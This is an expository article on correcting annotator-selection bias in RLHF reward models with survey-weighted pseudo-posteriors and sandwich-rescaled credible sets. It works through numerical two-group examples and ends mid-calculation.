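# Survey-weighted pseudo-posteriors for reward models trained on non-random annotator samples, and the calibration of their rescaled credible sets

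## Reward models and the people who label for them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models train it on comparisons in which a person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators are rarely a random sample of the people whose preferences the developers want the reward model to represent.

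Survey statisticians face the same problem when a survey reaches some people more easily than others, and for Bayesian models they correct for it in two steps. First, they weight each respondent's contribution to the likelihood by the inverse of that respondent's probability of entering the sample. Combining the weighted likelihood with a prior gives a distribution over the model's parameters, called the pseudo-posterior, whose spread is generally wrong. Second, they rescale this distribution so that a set with 95% posterior probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Statisticians developed and tested this procedure on survey data. Researchers have studied weighting and uncertainty intervals separately for reward models, but no published study appears to have applied the full procedure to one.

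### From a comparison to a reward

A single training example consists of a prompt x, two responses and a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

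The usual likelihood for such labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The reward contrast, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), equals the log-odds of preferring y₁ over y₂. A contrast of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 of preferring y₁, a contrast of 1 gives 0.73, and 2 gives 0.88.

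Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which weights every label equally regardless of who supplied it. Each label adds −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) to the loss, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the other one. The gradient of this term with respect to the reward difference has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the chosen response. A label therefore has a gradient of magnitude 0.1 if p was 0.9, and 0.8 if p was 0.2. When many people label the same comparison, the gradients cancel where the predicted probability of each response equals its share of the labels.

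In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number. If they hold the internal features fixed and train only the new layer, the task becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Liu and colleagues report that these vectors have 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

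Comparisons identify only reward contrasts, meaning differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and not absolute levels. Adding a constant to the rewards of both responses does not change any predicted probability, even if the constant differs between prompts. Any statement of uncertainty therefore has to be about contrasts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. It also treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process of human feedback.

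### Populations, pools and selection

The target population is the set of people whose preferences the reward model should represent. Some developers have no such population in mind. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Annotators in the first role should imitate the designers and need not resemble the public. Those who provide evidence about whether a medical answer is correct need expertise. Survey corrections are useful only when the pool needs to be representative, either because the labels are evidence of what a community thinks or because the annotators' authority rests on representing it.

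The annotator pool is the group of people whose labels reach the training data. Each member of the target population has some probability of being in the pool, called the inclusion probability. Selection is informative when inclusion is related to people's preferences even after accounting for the model's covariates. Savitsky and Toth (2015), in *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling*, describe a deliberate case from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose survey of workplace injuries gives a higher inclusion probability to groups of businesses with a history of high injury rates. A model fitted to the sample without correcting for this overstates how common injuries are among businesses in general.

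An ordinary reward model conditions only on the prompt and the responses, with no covariates for the annotator, so selection is informative whenever an over-represented group has different preferences. The developer can correct for this if they recorded the relevant characteristic. Suppose younger people join more often and that, within each age group, joining is unrelated to preferences. An analyst can then include age in the model or use it to build sampling weights, which are proportional to one over the inclusion probability. This is the logic of Donald Rubin's "missing at random" condition, under which, as *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains, the chance of observing a value depends only on data the analyst already has.

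Selection can also depend on something nobody recorded. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) gives the example of a survey about mood during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which people in a good mood were probably more willing to take part. An annotator pool could have the same problem if people who enjoy long, chatty answers are more willing to rate chatbots. Weighting by age, sex or country corrects for this only to the extent that those characteristics correlate with that preference.

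Survey designers usually know the inclusion probabilities because they set them. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) defines any sample without known inclusion probabilities as a nonprobability sample, with opt-in web panels as its main example. Annotator pools are nearly always nonprobability samples. Paid annotators supply most labels, often through crowd platforms or contractors (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*), although volunteers produced the public OpenAssistant conversations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the datasets open to outside analysis do not reliably identify the annotator behind each label.

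Product users are another source. Anthropic's notice on model training lists inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback or agree to share. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the data for Claude 4 included contributions from labelling services, paid contractors and consenting users. For the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, a system card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas mentions workers on "data work platforms" who do preference selection. Public documents rarely give more detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the training-data summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published under a California statute and found broad categories, such as users and human evaluators, but no named datasets. Outsiders cannot calculate anyone's inclusion probability from this information.

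A few projects recruit more carefully. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. This balancing addresses selection on those three characteristics but not selection on unrecorded tastes.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

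The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025). Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores for each question into a distribution over answers. Elle compared these distributions with the answers of 60 demographic groups and gave each model an alignment score for each group, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

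Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model. On the PRISM data, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for all respondents together. The ranking of groups by alignment was more stable across models. On the survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, with a high of 0.91 for income groups and a low of 0.05 for US citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Adding a demographic description to the prompt barely helped. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results describe an older generation of models. The results also include no information about who labelled for these models, so they cannot show that the make-up of the labeller pools produced the ranking.

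Another possible cause is the pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, with the same preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. Closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, and Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that many. In this respect the base model acts rather like a prior that gives way slowly to data, and reweighting annotators changes the data but not that prior.

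Even a perfectly representative pool would include annotators who label inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of responses to compare also limits what anyone can learn from the labels. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a language model in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. In the other sets, annotators who would have preferred such a response could not choose one, and weighting cannot recover comparisons that annotators never made.

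Given these findings, a reward model's scores cannot be treated as a direct poll of its annotators. The sampling problem remains, and a small example shows how large it is.

### A pool that leans towards one group

In a hypothetical example, the target population is split evenly between groups A and B. Recruitment reaches A more easily, so the annotator pool is 80% A and 20% B, and a member of A is four times as likely to be in it as a member of B. The annotators all compare the same two responses to a user who has suffered a loss. Response 1 offers secular comfort, and response 2 appeals to faith.

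| | Probability of preferring response 1 | Reward contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Group B | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Population (half A, half B) | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Pool (80% A, 20% B) | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The population rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, and the pool's rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. Because the contrasts are the log-odds of these rates, the population contrast is 0.20 rather than 0.27, the average of the two groups' contrasts. A reward model that learns from the pool gets the direction right but makes a nearly even split look like a clear preference.

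Later training amplifies the exaggeration. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard set-up, in which the optimised language model produces a response with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If both responses start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the population's contrast leads to odds of about 7 to 1 for response 1, while the pool's leads to odds of nearly 4,800 to 1.

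Collecting more labels does not remove this error. With one label per annotator, the observed share of votes for response 1 converges to 0.70, and the error converges to 0.15. A random sample of 11 people would have a typical error of the same size. Kawano and colleagues explain the general result, due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, through the data defect correlation, which is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. In a large population, even a small correlation can make a sample much less accurate than a random sample of the same size. If a survey reaches 3 million of 300 million people with a correlation of 0.005, its estimate is about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random. In the two-group example, the correlation is just under 0.01 for a pool of 1,000 annotators from a population of one million.

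### Coverage and the other meaning of calibration

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior with a likelihood to produce a posterior distribution over the unknown quantity. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. For a single reward contrast, it is usually the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the posterior draws. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the set contains the true value. A set is calibrated if its coverage equals its stated level. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), among other papers, uses the term this way.

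The two-group example fails this test badly. The usual large-sample interval is the estimated contrast plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and a posterior with a weak prior gives nearly the same interval. Under the binomial distribution, this interval has a 66% chance of containing the population's 0.20 with 25 labels from the pool, a 12% chance with 100, and almost no chance with 400, because it shrinks around the wrong number as labels are added. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in polling for the 2024 US presidential election, with larger errors in the states with larger samples.

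A credible set that weighting has centred correctly can still have the wrong width, which rescaling is meant to correct. When the model is wrong, the posterior covariance need not match the covariance of the estimate across repeated samples. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) shows that for large samples coverage is correct if the two covariances agree.

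Machine-learning researchers mostly use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among comparisons where a reward model predicts a 70% preference for one response, about 70% of labels should favor that response. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across bins of predictions. They applied it to reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model must pick the best of four responses. Models with a low calibration error also tended to be accurate.

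Frequencies of this kind always refer to some distribution of people and comparisons. Du and colleagues note that an AI judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated on another. The same holds when the people change. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for instance, aims for sets of reward functions whose combined votes match the annotators' split, but if the annotator pool is skewed, a perfect match reproduces the skew.

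Calibrated predictions do not guarantee credible intervals with correct coverage, or the reverse. In the two-group example, a reward model with a contrast of 0.85 predicts 0.70, and new labels from the same annotator pool match that almost exactly. Its calibration error is close to zero, but given enough labels, its credible interval almost never contains the population's value. A developer who checks predictions against held-out labels from the original annotators will therefore not detect the 0.15 error. Conversely, an interval from 20 randomly chosen people can have close to 95% coverage even though its midpoint is often off by ten percentage points as a prediction.

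## The weighted likelihood and the pseudo-posterior

Survey statisticians correct an error like the 0.15 in the two-group example by giving each respondent a weight equal to one divided by their probability of entering the sample. Someone with a 1 in 400 chance counts as 400 people.

### From a weighted total to a weighted log-likelihood

Suppose each person k in a population of N people has some number y_k, and an analyst wants the total over the population. The inverse-probability estimate divides each sampled value by that person's inclusion probability π_k and adds up the results:

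estimated total = Σ y_k / π_k, with the sum running over the sample.

The same estimate can be written as a sum over the whole population, with terms I_k y_k / π_k, where I_k is 1 if person k is in the sample and 0 otherwise. Across repeated samples I_k averages π_k, which cancels the denominator and leaves y_k, so the estimate is right on average. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, note that this holds for any characteristic, as long as every inclusion probability is above zero.

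They also give the bias of the unweighted estimate. As a fraction of the true total, it is almost exactly the correlation between y and π multiplied by the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of y and π. In the two-group example, with y equal to 1 for people who prefer response 1 and 0 for the others, the correlation is 0.50 and the coefficients of variation are 0.90 and 0.60. Their product is 0.27, which is the error of 0.15 divided by the true rate of 0.55. The bias disappears if inclusion is unrelated to preference or if everyone has the same inclusion probability.

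To apply this to a model, let y_k be the log-likelihood of person k's labels under parameters θ. The population total is then the log-likelihood the analyst would have computed if everyone had supplied labels. The weighted sum over the sample is an unbiased estimate of this total at every θ, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the total's gradient because differentiation is linear. At the parameters that fit the whole population best, the weighted gradient averages zero across repeated samples, so a large sample gives an estimate close to those parameters.

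The argument applies only to the log-likelihood. Exponentiating an unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood generally gives a biased estimate of the likelihood, which the posterior depends on. This is why Savitsky and Toth describe their method's result as a noisy approximation to the posterior.

### The formula for preference data

Let annotator i have sampling weight w_i, and let Δ_ij(θ) be the reward of the response that i chose in comparison j minus the reward of the response i rejected. The pseudo-posterior for a Bradley-Terry reward model is

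p(θ | labels, weights) ∝ p(θ) × Π_i Π_j σ(Δ_ij(θ))^(w_i).

The first factor is the prior and the double product is the pseudo-likelihood. In the log pseudo-likelihood, each label's term is multiplied by its annotator's weight w_i. So if the model gives a label probability p, the gradient of that label's term with respect to the reward difference has magnitude w_i(1 − p).

In the two-group example, the weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. If 1,000 annotators give one label each and vote exactly at their groups' rates, Response 1 gets 640 votes from A and 60 from B, or 400 + 150 = 550 after weighting. Response 2 gets 160 and 140, or 100 + 350 = 450 after weighting. With a flat prior on the contrast, the pseudo-posterior peaks at a preference rate of 0.55 and a contrast of 0.20, which are the population's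 values.

Savitsky and Toth wanted a method that would work with any model the analyst had chosen. The analyst needs only the sampled data and the weights, not further details of the survey design or data on people outside the sample. The algorithm that draws from the posterior changes only to include the weights. They tried the method on 8,595 business establishments in a US survey of job openings and labour turnover, which is more likely to include larger employers. Leaving out the weights changed the estimated regression coefficients considerably.

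Weighted losses are already common in reward modelling, but the weights usually don't correct for how annotators were selected. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data from mixed sources, many of them labelled by language models, by how useful the data are for a target task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest lower weights for annotators who answer inconsistently. Both use a loss of the form Σ w_i × loss_i, but neither sum estimates the population's log-likelihood. Weighting by consistency can introduce a new selection effect if people who answer inconsistently also have different preferences.

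### What the weights should add up to

The weights 0.625 and 2.5 are inverse inclusion probabilities rescaled to sum to 1,000. If the population has one million people, a pool of 800 from A and 200 from B implies inclusion probabilities of 0.0016 and 0.0004, so the raw weights are 625 and 2,500. These sum to one million, and using them would give the pseudo-posterior the precision of a million labels. Its 95% interval for the contrast would be 0.20 ± 0.004, compared with 0.20 ± 0.12 under the rescaled weights.

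Savitsky and Toth divide each raw weight by the average raw weight in the sample, so that the weights sum to the sample size n. Ordinary training does not need this step, because multiplying every weight by a constant does not move the minimum of the loss. In a posterior, the constant affects both the posterior's width and the prior's influence. If the weights sum to 1, as they do when code averages the loss over the data, the prior can outweigh the data from a thousand annotators.

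Even n is usually too generous. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people contribute much of it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted labels are worth about 640 labels from a simple random sample. The design effect is the variance under the actual sampling divided by the variance under simple random sampling of the same size, which here is 1,000/640 = 1.56. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, writes the same quantity as one plus the relative variance of the weights.

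Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. As Spencer remarks, an unweighted estimate would do as well or better in that case, so the formula is most reliable when weighting is unnecessary. In the two-group example the weights and the outcome are related, and the exact effective sample size depends on whether recruiters fix the group sizes. If they fix them at 800 and 200, the weighted rate is as precise as one from 792 randomly chosen people. If the group sizes vary by chance from pool to pool, the effective sample size is about 603.

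The formula also ignores any reduction in bias, which is the purpose of weighting. It approximates only variance, as Little and Vartivarian note in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* When group sizes vary by chance, weighting raises the standard error of the preference rate from 0.014 to 0.020 but removes a bias of 0.15. If the weights were very uneven and preferences differed little between groups, the added variance could outweigh the reduction in bias.

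In the example, the weighted votes are 550 to 450, and the pseudo-posterior is exactly as wide as if 1,000 randomly chosen people had voted that way. Savitsky and Toth expected the weights to make it wider than that, to reflect the extra uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-level Models Using the Survey-Weighted Pseudo-Posterior* (Williams, McGuire and Savitsky, 2025) gives the general large-sample result that the pseudo-posterior behaves as if the data came from a simple random sample. If group sizes vary by chance, the pseudo-posterior's 95% interval for the contrast would contain the true value about 87% of the time.

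An obvious repair is to make the weights sum to n divided by the design effect, as Rao and Wu proposed in 2010 for estimating a single mean or total. Williams and Savitsky (2019), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation Under Complex Sampling*, object that a single sum cannot account for the many design effects in a model with many parameters. For example, with group sizes fixed at 800 and 200, the reward contrast on which groups A and B disagree has an effective sample size of 792, while a contrast on which both groups prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.55 has one of 640. No single total weight gives both intervals the right width, so the later correction uses a full matrix, the sandwich covariance.

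### When the pseudo-posterior converges on the truth

A posterior is consistent if it concentrates on the true distribution as the data grow. Savitsky and Toth proved this for the pseudo-posterior by considering a sequence of ever larger populations with a sample from each. Their theorem bounds the average pseudo-posterior probability of all models at a distance of at least Mξ from the truth, where ξ shrinks towards zero:

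average probability ≤ 16γ²(γ + C) / ((Kf + 1 − 2γ)² N ξ²) + 5γ exp(−K n ξ² / 2γ).

Here M and K are sufficiently large constants, f is the sampling fraction n/N, γ is an upper bound on the reciprocal of the smallest inclusion probability, and C measures how strongly one person's inclusion depends on another's. The bound goes to zero because ξ shrinks slowly enough for Nξ² and nξ² to keep growing. The average is over both the generation of the population and the drawing of the sample.

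The theorem needs three conditions on the sampling. First, every person's inclusion probability π_i must stay above some positive minimum, so everyone in the population has a chance of being sampled. Second, the sample must remain a roughly stable fraction of the population as both grow. Third, the dependence between any two people's inclusion must fade as the population size N grows. If π_ij is the probability that i and j are both in the sample, the ratio π_ij / (π_i π_j) must approach 1 at a rate of 1/N. Simple random sampling meets this third condition. When 1,000 people are sampled from a million, for example, the ratio is 0.999 for every pair.

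The remaining conditions come from earlier work on ordinary posteriors. The model class must not be too complex for the amount of data, and the prior must put enough probability near the truth and very little on the most complex models. Savitsky and Toth emphasise that the two sets of conditions are separate. If the ordinary posterior would miss the truth even with data on the entire population, the pseudo-posterior misses it too, however good the sampling, because weights correct for who is in the sample and cannot fix a wrong likelihood.

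A consistency theorem does not guarantee accuracy at any particular sample size, and the bound suggests that convergence is slow when some people are very unlikely to be sampled. In the example with one million people, γ is 2,500. Savitsky and Toth note that convergence slows as the lowest inclusion probabilities fall and as dependence between people rises.

### Dependence within clusters

The fading-dependence condition excludes many real surveys. For example, a survey that samples households and then interviews one person in each can never include two members of the same household, however large the population. *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling with Unattenuated Dependence* (Williams and Savitsky, 2018) relaxes the condition. In a population of N people, consistency still holds if dependence persists in a number of pairs proportional to N, out of about N²/2 pairs in total.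 Clusters of bounded size satisfy this. Dependence can take any form within a cluster but must still fade between clusters.

One simulation used a population of 6,000 people in 200 areas, each with ten households of three. Areas and people with high values of a variable that also affected the outcome were more likely to be sampled, and the fitted model left that variable out. As the sample grew from 50 to 800 people, the weighted estimates converged on the population curve, while the unweighted ones stayed biased.

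In a second simulation, Williams and Savitsky deliberately violated the relaxed condition. They sorted the population by the same kind of variable, split it into a high half and a low half, and took one half as the sample, each with equal probability. Everyone's inclusion probability was therefore 0.5, so the weights were equal and corrected nothing. The bias persisted as the population grew from 100 to 1,600. When they instead sorted people into groups of 50 and chose the high or low half separately in each group, the error shrank as the theory predicts.

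Annotator recruitment could come close to the failing design. Suppose a developer picks one of two labelling contractors by a coin toss, and each contractor recruits from a different half of the target population. Every person has the same chance of inclusion and the inverse-probability weights are correct, but the reward model still learns the preferences of only one half. More labels from the chosen contractor would not correct this. If the developer instead chose many small contractors independently, the errors would average out.

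### People first, comparisons second

Preference data are selected in two stages, first when a person enters the pool and then when that person labels some of the comparisons. Survey statisticians call this a two-stage design. Haziza and Beaumont give the inclusion probability of a final unit as a product. For a label, the product is π_i × π_j|i, where π_i is the probability that person i enters the pool and π_j|i is the probability that i then receives comparison j. The full population is every person's verdict on every comparison, and a label's sampling weight is proportional to 1/(π_i π_j|i).

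Developers often know the second factor, because their own software assigns the comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, mainly to get more votes on closely matched ones. They fit a Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model and weight each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair, so that the scores refer to a uniform distribution over pairs. The weights omit the first factor. About 90,000 people had voted by January 2024, but they had all found the site themselves, and nobody knows their inclusion probabilities.

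The second factor also determines how to weight labels from people who label different numbers of comparisons. If the software assigns person i a random n_i of the M available comparisons, then π_j|i is n_i/M, and each label's weight is proportional to 1/(π_i n_i). The total weight of person i's labels is then proportional to 1/π_i, regardless of how many there are. If an analyst weights each label by 1/π_i alone, a person's total weight also grows with n_i.

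The difference can be large. Suppose the pool of 800 from A and 200 from B labels many comparisons like the one in the example, with the same preference rates. Suppose also that each member of A labels 20 comparisons and each member of B labels 5.

| Weight on each label | A's share of the total weight | Estimated rate for response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94% | 0.77 |
| 1/π_i | 80% | 0.70 |
| 1/(π_i n_i) | 50% | 0.55 |

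Weighting by 1/π_i alone gives 0.70, the same rate as the unweighted pool with one label per annotator. The weights correct for members of A being four times as likely to join as members of B, but members of A also produce four times as many labels each, which cancels the correction.

Biostatisticians call this problem informative cluster size, meaning that an outcome is related to the number of observations in its cluster. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give a toxicology example in which animals that are more susceptible to a poison have both smaller litters and a higher proportion of pups with birth defects. The average over pups then differs from the average over litters. The usual way to estimate the average over litters is to use the weights derived above. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised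 trials* recommends weighting each observation by one over the size of its cluster, so that every cluster has a total weight of 1.

Either average can be appropriate, depending on the target population. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) asks trial investigators to state whether individuals or clusters count equally, because the two choices define different quantities. A company that wants a reward model to reflect the typical conversation on its product might reasonably let heavy users count for more. If the target population consists of people, each annotator should have a total weight of 1/π_i. This weighting loses precision when the number of labels is unrelated to preferences, as Seaman and colleagues warn about methods for informative cluster size.

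Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply per-annotator weighting to language models. They average the loss over each person's labels, which they call "one person, one voice", and then multiply by a probability π, whereas the survey formula divides by a probability. The two agree because their π has a different meaning, the chance that a lottery would draw an existing annotator into a panel that matches the US adult population on seven characteristics, such as age, education and religion. Someone from a group that is scarce in the pool has a high chance of being drawn. In the two-group example, a panel of 100 from A and 100 from B would take one in eight members of A and one in two members of B. These chances are in the ratio 1 to 4, as are the weights 0.625 and 2.5.

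Sana and colleagues tested the weights on PRISM with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They judged the results against principles drawn up by a representative US panel. Weighted training did better than unweighted under all six ways of aggregating the rankings. Training on a single panel of 145 people did better still, although the weighted loss equals the average loss over all possible panels and uses more data.

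The two-stage view also changes what n should mean in the normalisation. The pool in the table has 1,000 annotators and 17,000 labels. If the weights sum to 17,000, the intervals are about a quarter as wide as they are if the weights sum to 1,000. The larger sum would be right if labels from one person were as independent as labels from different people, and the smaller if each person's labels only repeated a single opinion. Real annotators fall between these two cases, and where they fall depends on the contrast being estimated.

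A preference dataset can come from few people. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from 143 users in Anthropic's HH dataset, an early public collection of preference data, or about 2,370 per person. OpenAssistant has about five per person and Chatbot Arena fewer than three. The relaxed theorem covers such data if each person forms a cluster of bounded size and the number of people grows. Adding labels from the same 143 people does not meet that condition. It improves the estimate of what those people think, but weighting cannot make up for having so few people from the public.

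### Why the pseudo-posterior is not an ordinary posterior

Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the observed data, which the pseudo-likelihood is not. If the preference rate for one comparison is 0.55, the two possible labels have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. An annotator from B has weight 2.5, and raising the probabilities to that power gives 0.22 and 0.14, which sum to 0.36. In effect, the annotator's label counts as two and a half identical labels. Raising the original probabilities to the power 0.625 gives values that sum to 1.30. Neither sum is 1, so no process could generate labels with these probabilities.

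Williams and colleagues describe the model as only partially generative. An analyst can use it to simulate the population's preferences but not the observed sample, because it does not describe how people entered the pool. The weights correct the balance between groups, but the formula omits the uncertainty from drawing this pool rather than another. Williams and Savitsky therefore treat the pseudo-likelihood as a misspecified likelihood, even when the population model is correct.

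A fully Bayesian analysis would model the selection as well. In *Fully Bayesian estimation under informative sampling*, León-Novelo and Savitsky add a model of how inclusion probabilities depend on the outcome. According to Williams and Savitsky, the resulting credible sets have correct coverage in a simple one-stage design and tend to be more efficient than those from the pseudo-posterior. But the added model has to be right, and each posterior draw requires a numerical integral and a custom algorithm. As of 2019 nobody had applied the approach to designs with several stages of clustering, and preference data have at least two stages. The pseudo-posterior requires only a weight for each annotator, but its width needs a separate correction.

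## Rescaling the credible sets by curvature

In the two-group example, the pseudo-posterior has the right centre but is too narrow if people enter the pool at random. Its width depends only on the curvature of the weighted log-likelihood. The estimate's variation across samples also depends on how much the weighted score varies, and the pseudo-posterior contains no information about that.

### Two covariances for one estimate

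A label's score is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. The weighted estimate θ̂ is the value at which the weighted scores sum to zero. Let S(θ) be that sum and θ₀ the population's value. In a large sample θ̂ lies close to θ₀, so a straight-line approximation gives

0 = S(θ̂) ≈ S(θ₀) − H(θ̂ − θ₀), and therefore θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹S(θ₀).

Here H is the expected curvature of the negative weighted log-likelihood, and J is the variance of S(θ₀) across repeated populations and samples. The covariance of θ̂ is then H⁻¹JH⁻¹, called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

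The pseudo-posterior has a different covariance, approximately H⁻¹ in large samples. Near its peak, the log pseudo-likelihood is approximately a constant minus ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), which is the logarithm of a normal density with that covariance. The prior stays the same as data accumulate, so in large samples it has almost no effect on this shape.

The two covariances agree when J = H. A correct likelihood and a simple random sample guarantee this equality, which statisticians call Bartlett's second identity. For example, in a single comparison where people prefer response 1 with probability p, the score with respect to the contrast is 1 − p for a vote for response 1 and −p for a vote for response 2. The variance of the score and the curvature are both p(1 − p).

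Weighting breaks the equality between the curvature H and the score variance J because a weight w multiplies a label's contribution to H by w but its contribution to J by w². Clustering also breaks it because labels from one person have correlated scores, which adds covariances to J and leaves H unchanged.

Williams and Savitsky derive J for designs with unequal inclusion probabilities. With raw weights of 1/π_i and averages taken over a population of N people, their result is

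J_weighted = J_random + (1/N) Σ E[(1/π_i − 1) s_i s_iᵀ],

where s_i is person i's score. J_random describes the natural variation among people, and the sum adds the variation from seeing only some of them. It vanishes if everyone is in the sample and grows as inclusion probabilities fall. The formula covers unequal weights but not clusters. More generally, as Williams and Savitsky (2020), in *Pseudo-Bayesian Inference for Complex Survey Data*, summarise it, less efficient designs such as cluster sampling raise J, and more efficient designs such as stratified sampling, which draws from each group separately, lower it.

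### One label from each of 1,000 people

In the two-group example, the weights are 0.625 for group A and 2.5 for group B, they sum to 1,000, and the population's preference rate is 0.55. The curvature for the single contrast is therefore

H = 1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 247.5.

The pseudo-posterior's variance is 1/247.5 = 0.0040, and its standard deviation is 0.064.

A vote for response 1 has a score of 0.45, and a vote for response 2 has a score of −0.55. Members of A prefer response 1 with probability 0.80, so their average squared score is 0.80 × 0.2025 + 0.20 × 0.3025 = 0.2225. The same calculation for B, with a probability of 0.30, gives 0.2725. If people enter the pool at random, so that the group sizes vary around 800 and 200,

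J = 800 × 0.625² × 0.2225 + 200 × 2.5² × 0.2725 = 69.5 + 340.6 ≈ 410.

Group B supplies a fifth of the labels but more than four fifths of J. The sandwich variance is 410/247.5² = 0.0067, so the standard deviation is 0.082, which is 1.29 times the pseudo-posterior's. A nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 posterior standard deviations to each side of the estimate, or only 1.28 of the estimate's actual standard deviations, so it covers the population's contrast about 80% of the time.

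Quotas improve matters. If recruiters stop at exactly 800 and 200, the balance between the groups no longer varies by chance, and each label varies only around its own group's rate. The variances are then 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for A and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for B, so

J = 800 × 0.625² × 0.16 + 200 × 2.5² × 0.21 = 50 + 262.5 ≈ 312.

Coverage rises to about 86%. Williams and Savitsky's formula would give 410 for both this case and the previous one, because it uses only individual inclusion probabilities, which quotas leave unchanged.

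### Twenty labels from each of 50 people

Now suppose the 1,000 labels come from 50 people who each label 20 comparisons, with the same preference rates as before. On average, 40 of these people belong to A and 10 to B. H is still 247.5 because the number of labels and their weights have not changed.

For J, the scores have to be added up within each person before squaring. A member of A prefers response 1 at a rate 0.25 above the population's, so the sum of that person's 20 scores averages 20 × 0.25 = 5. If the labels vary independently around the group's rate, the average squared sum is 20 × 0.16 + 5² = 28.2. For a member of B it is 20 × 0.21 + 5² = 29.2. Then

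J = 40 × 0.625² × 28.2 + 10 × 2.5² × 29.2 = 440.6 + 1,825 ≈ 2,266.

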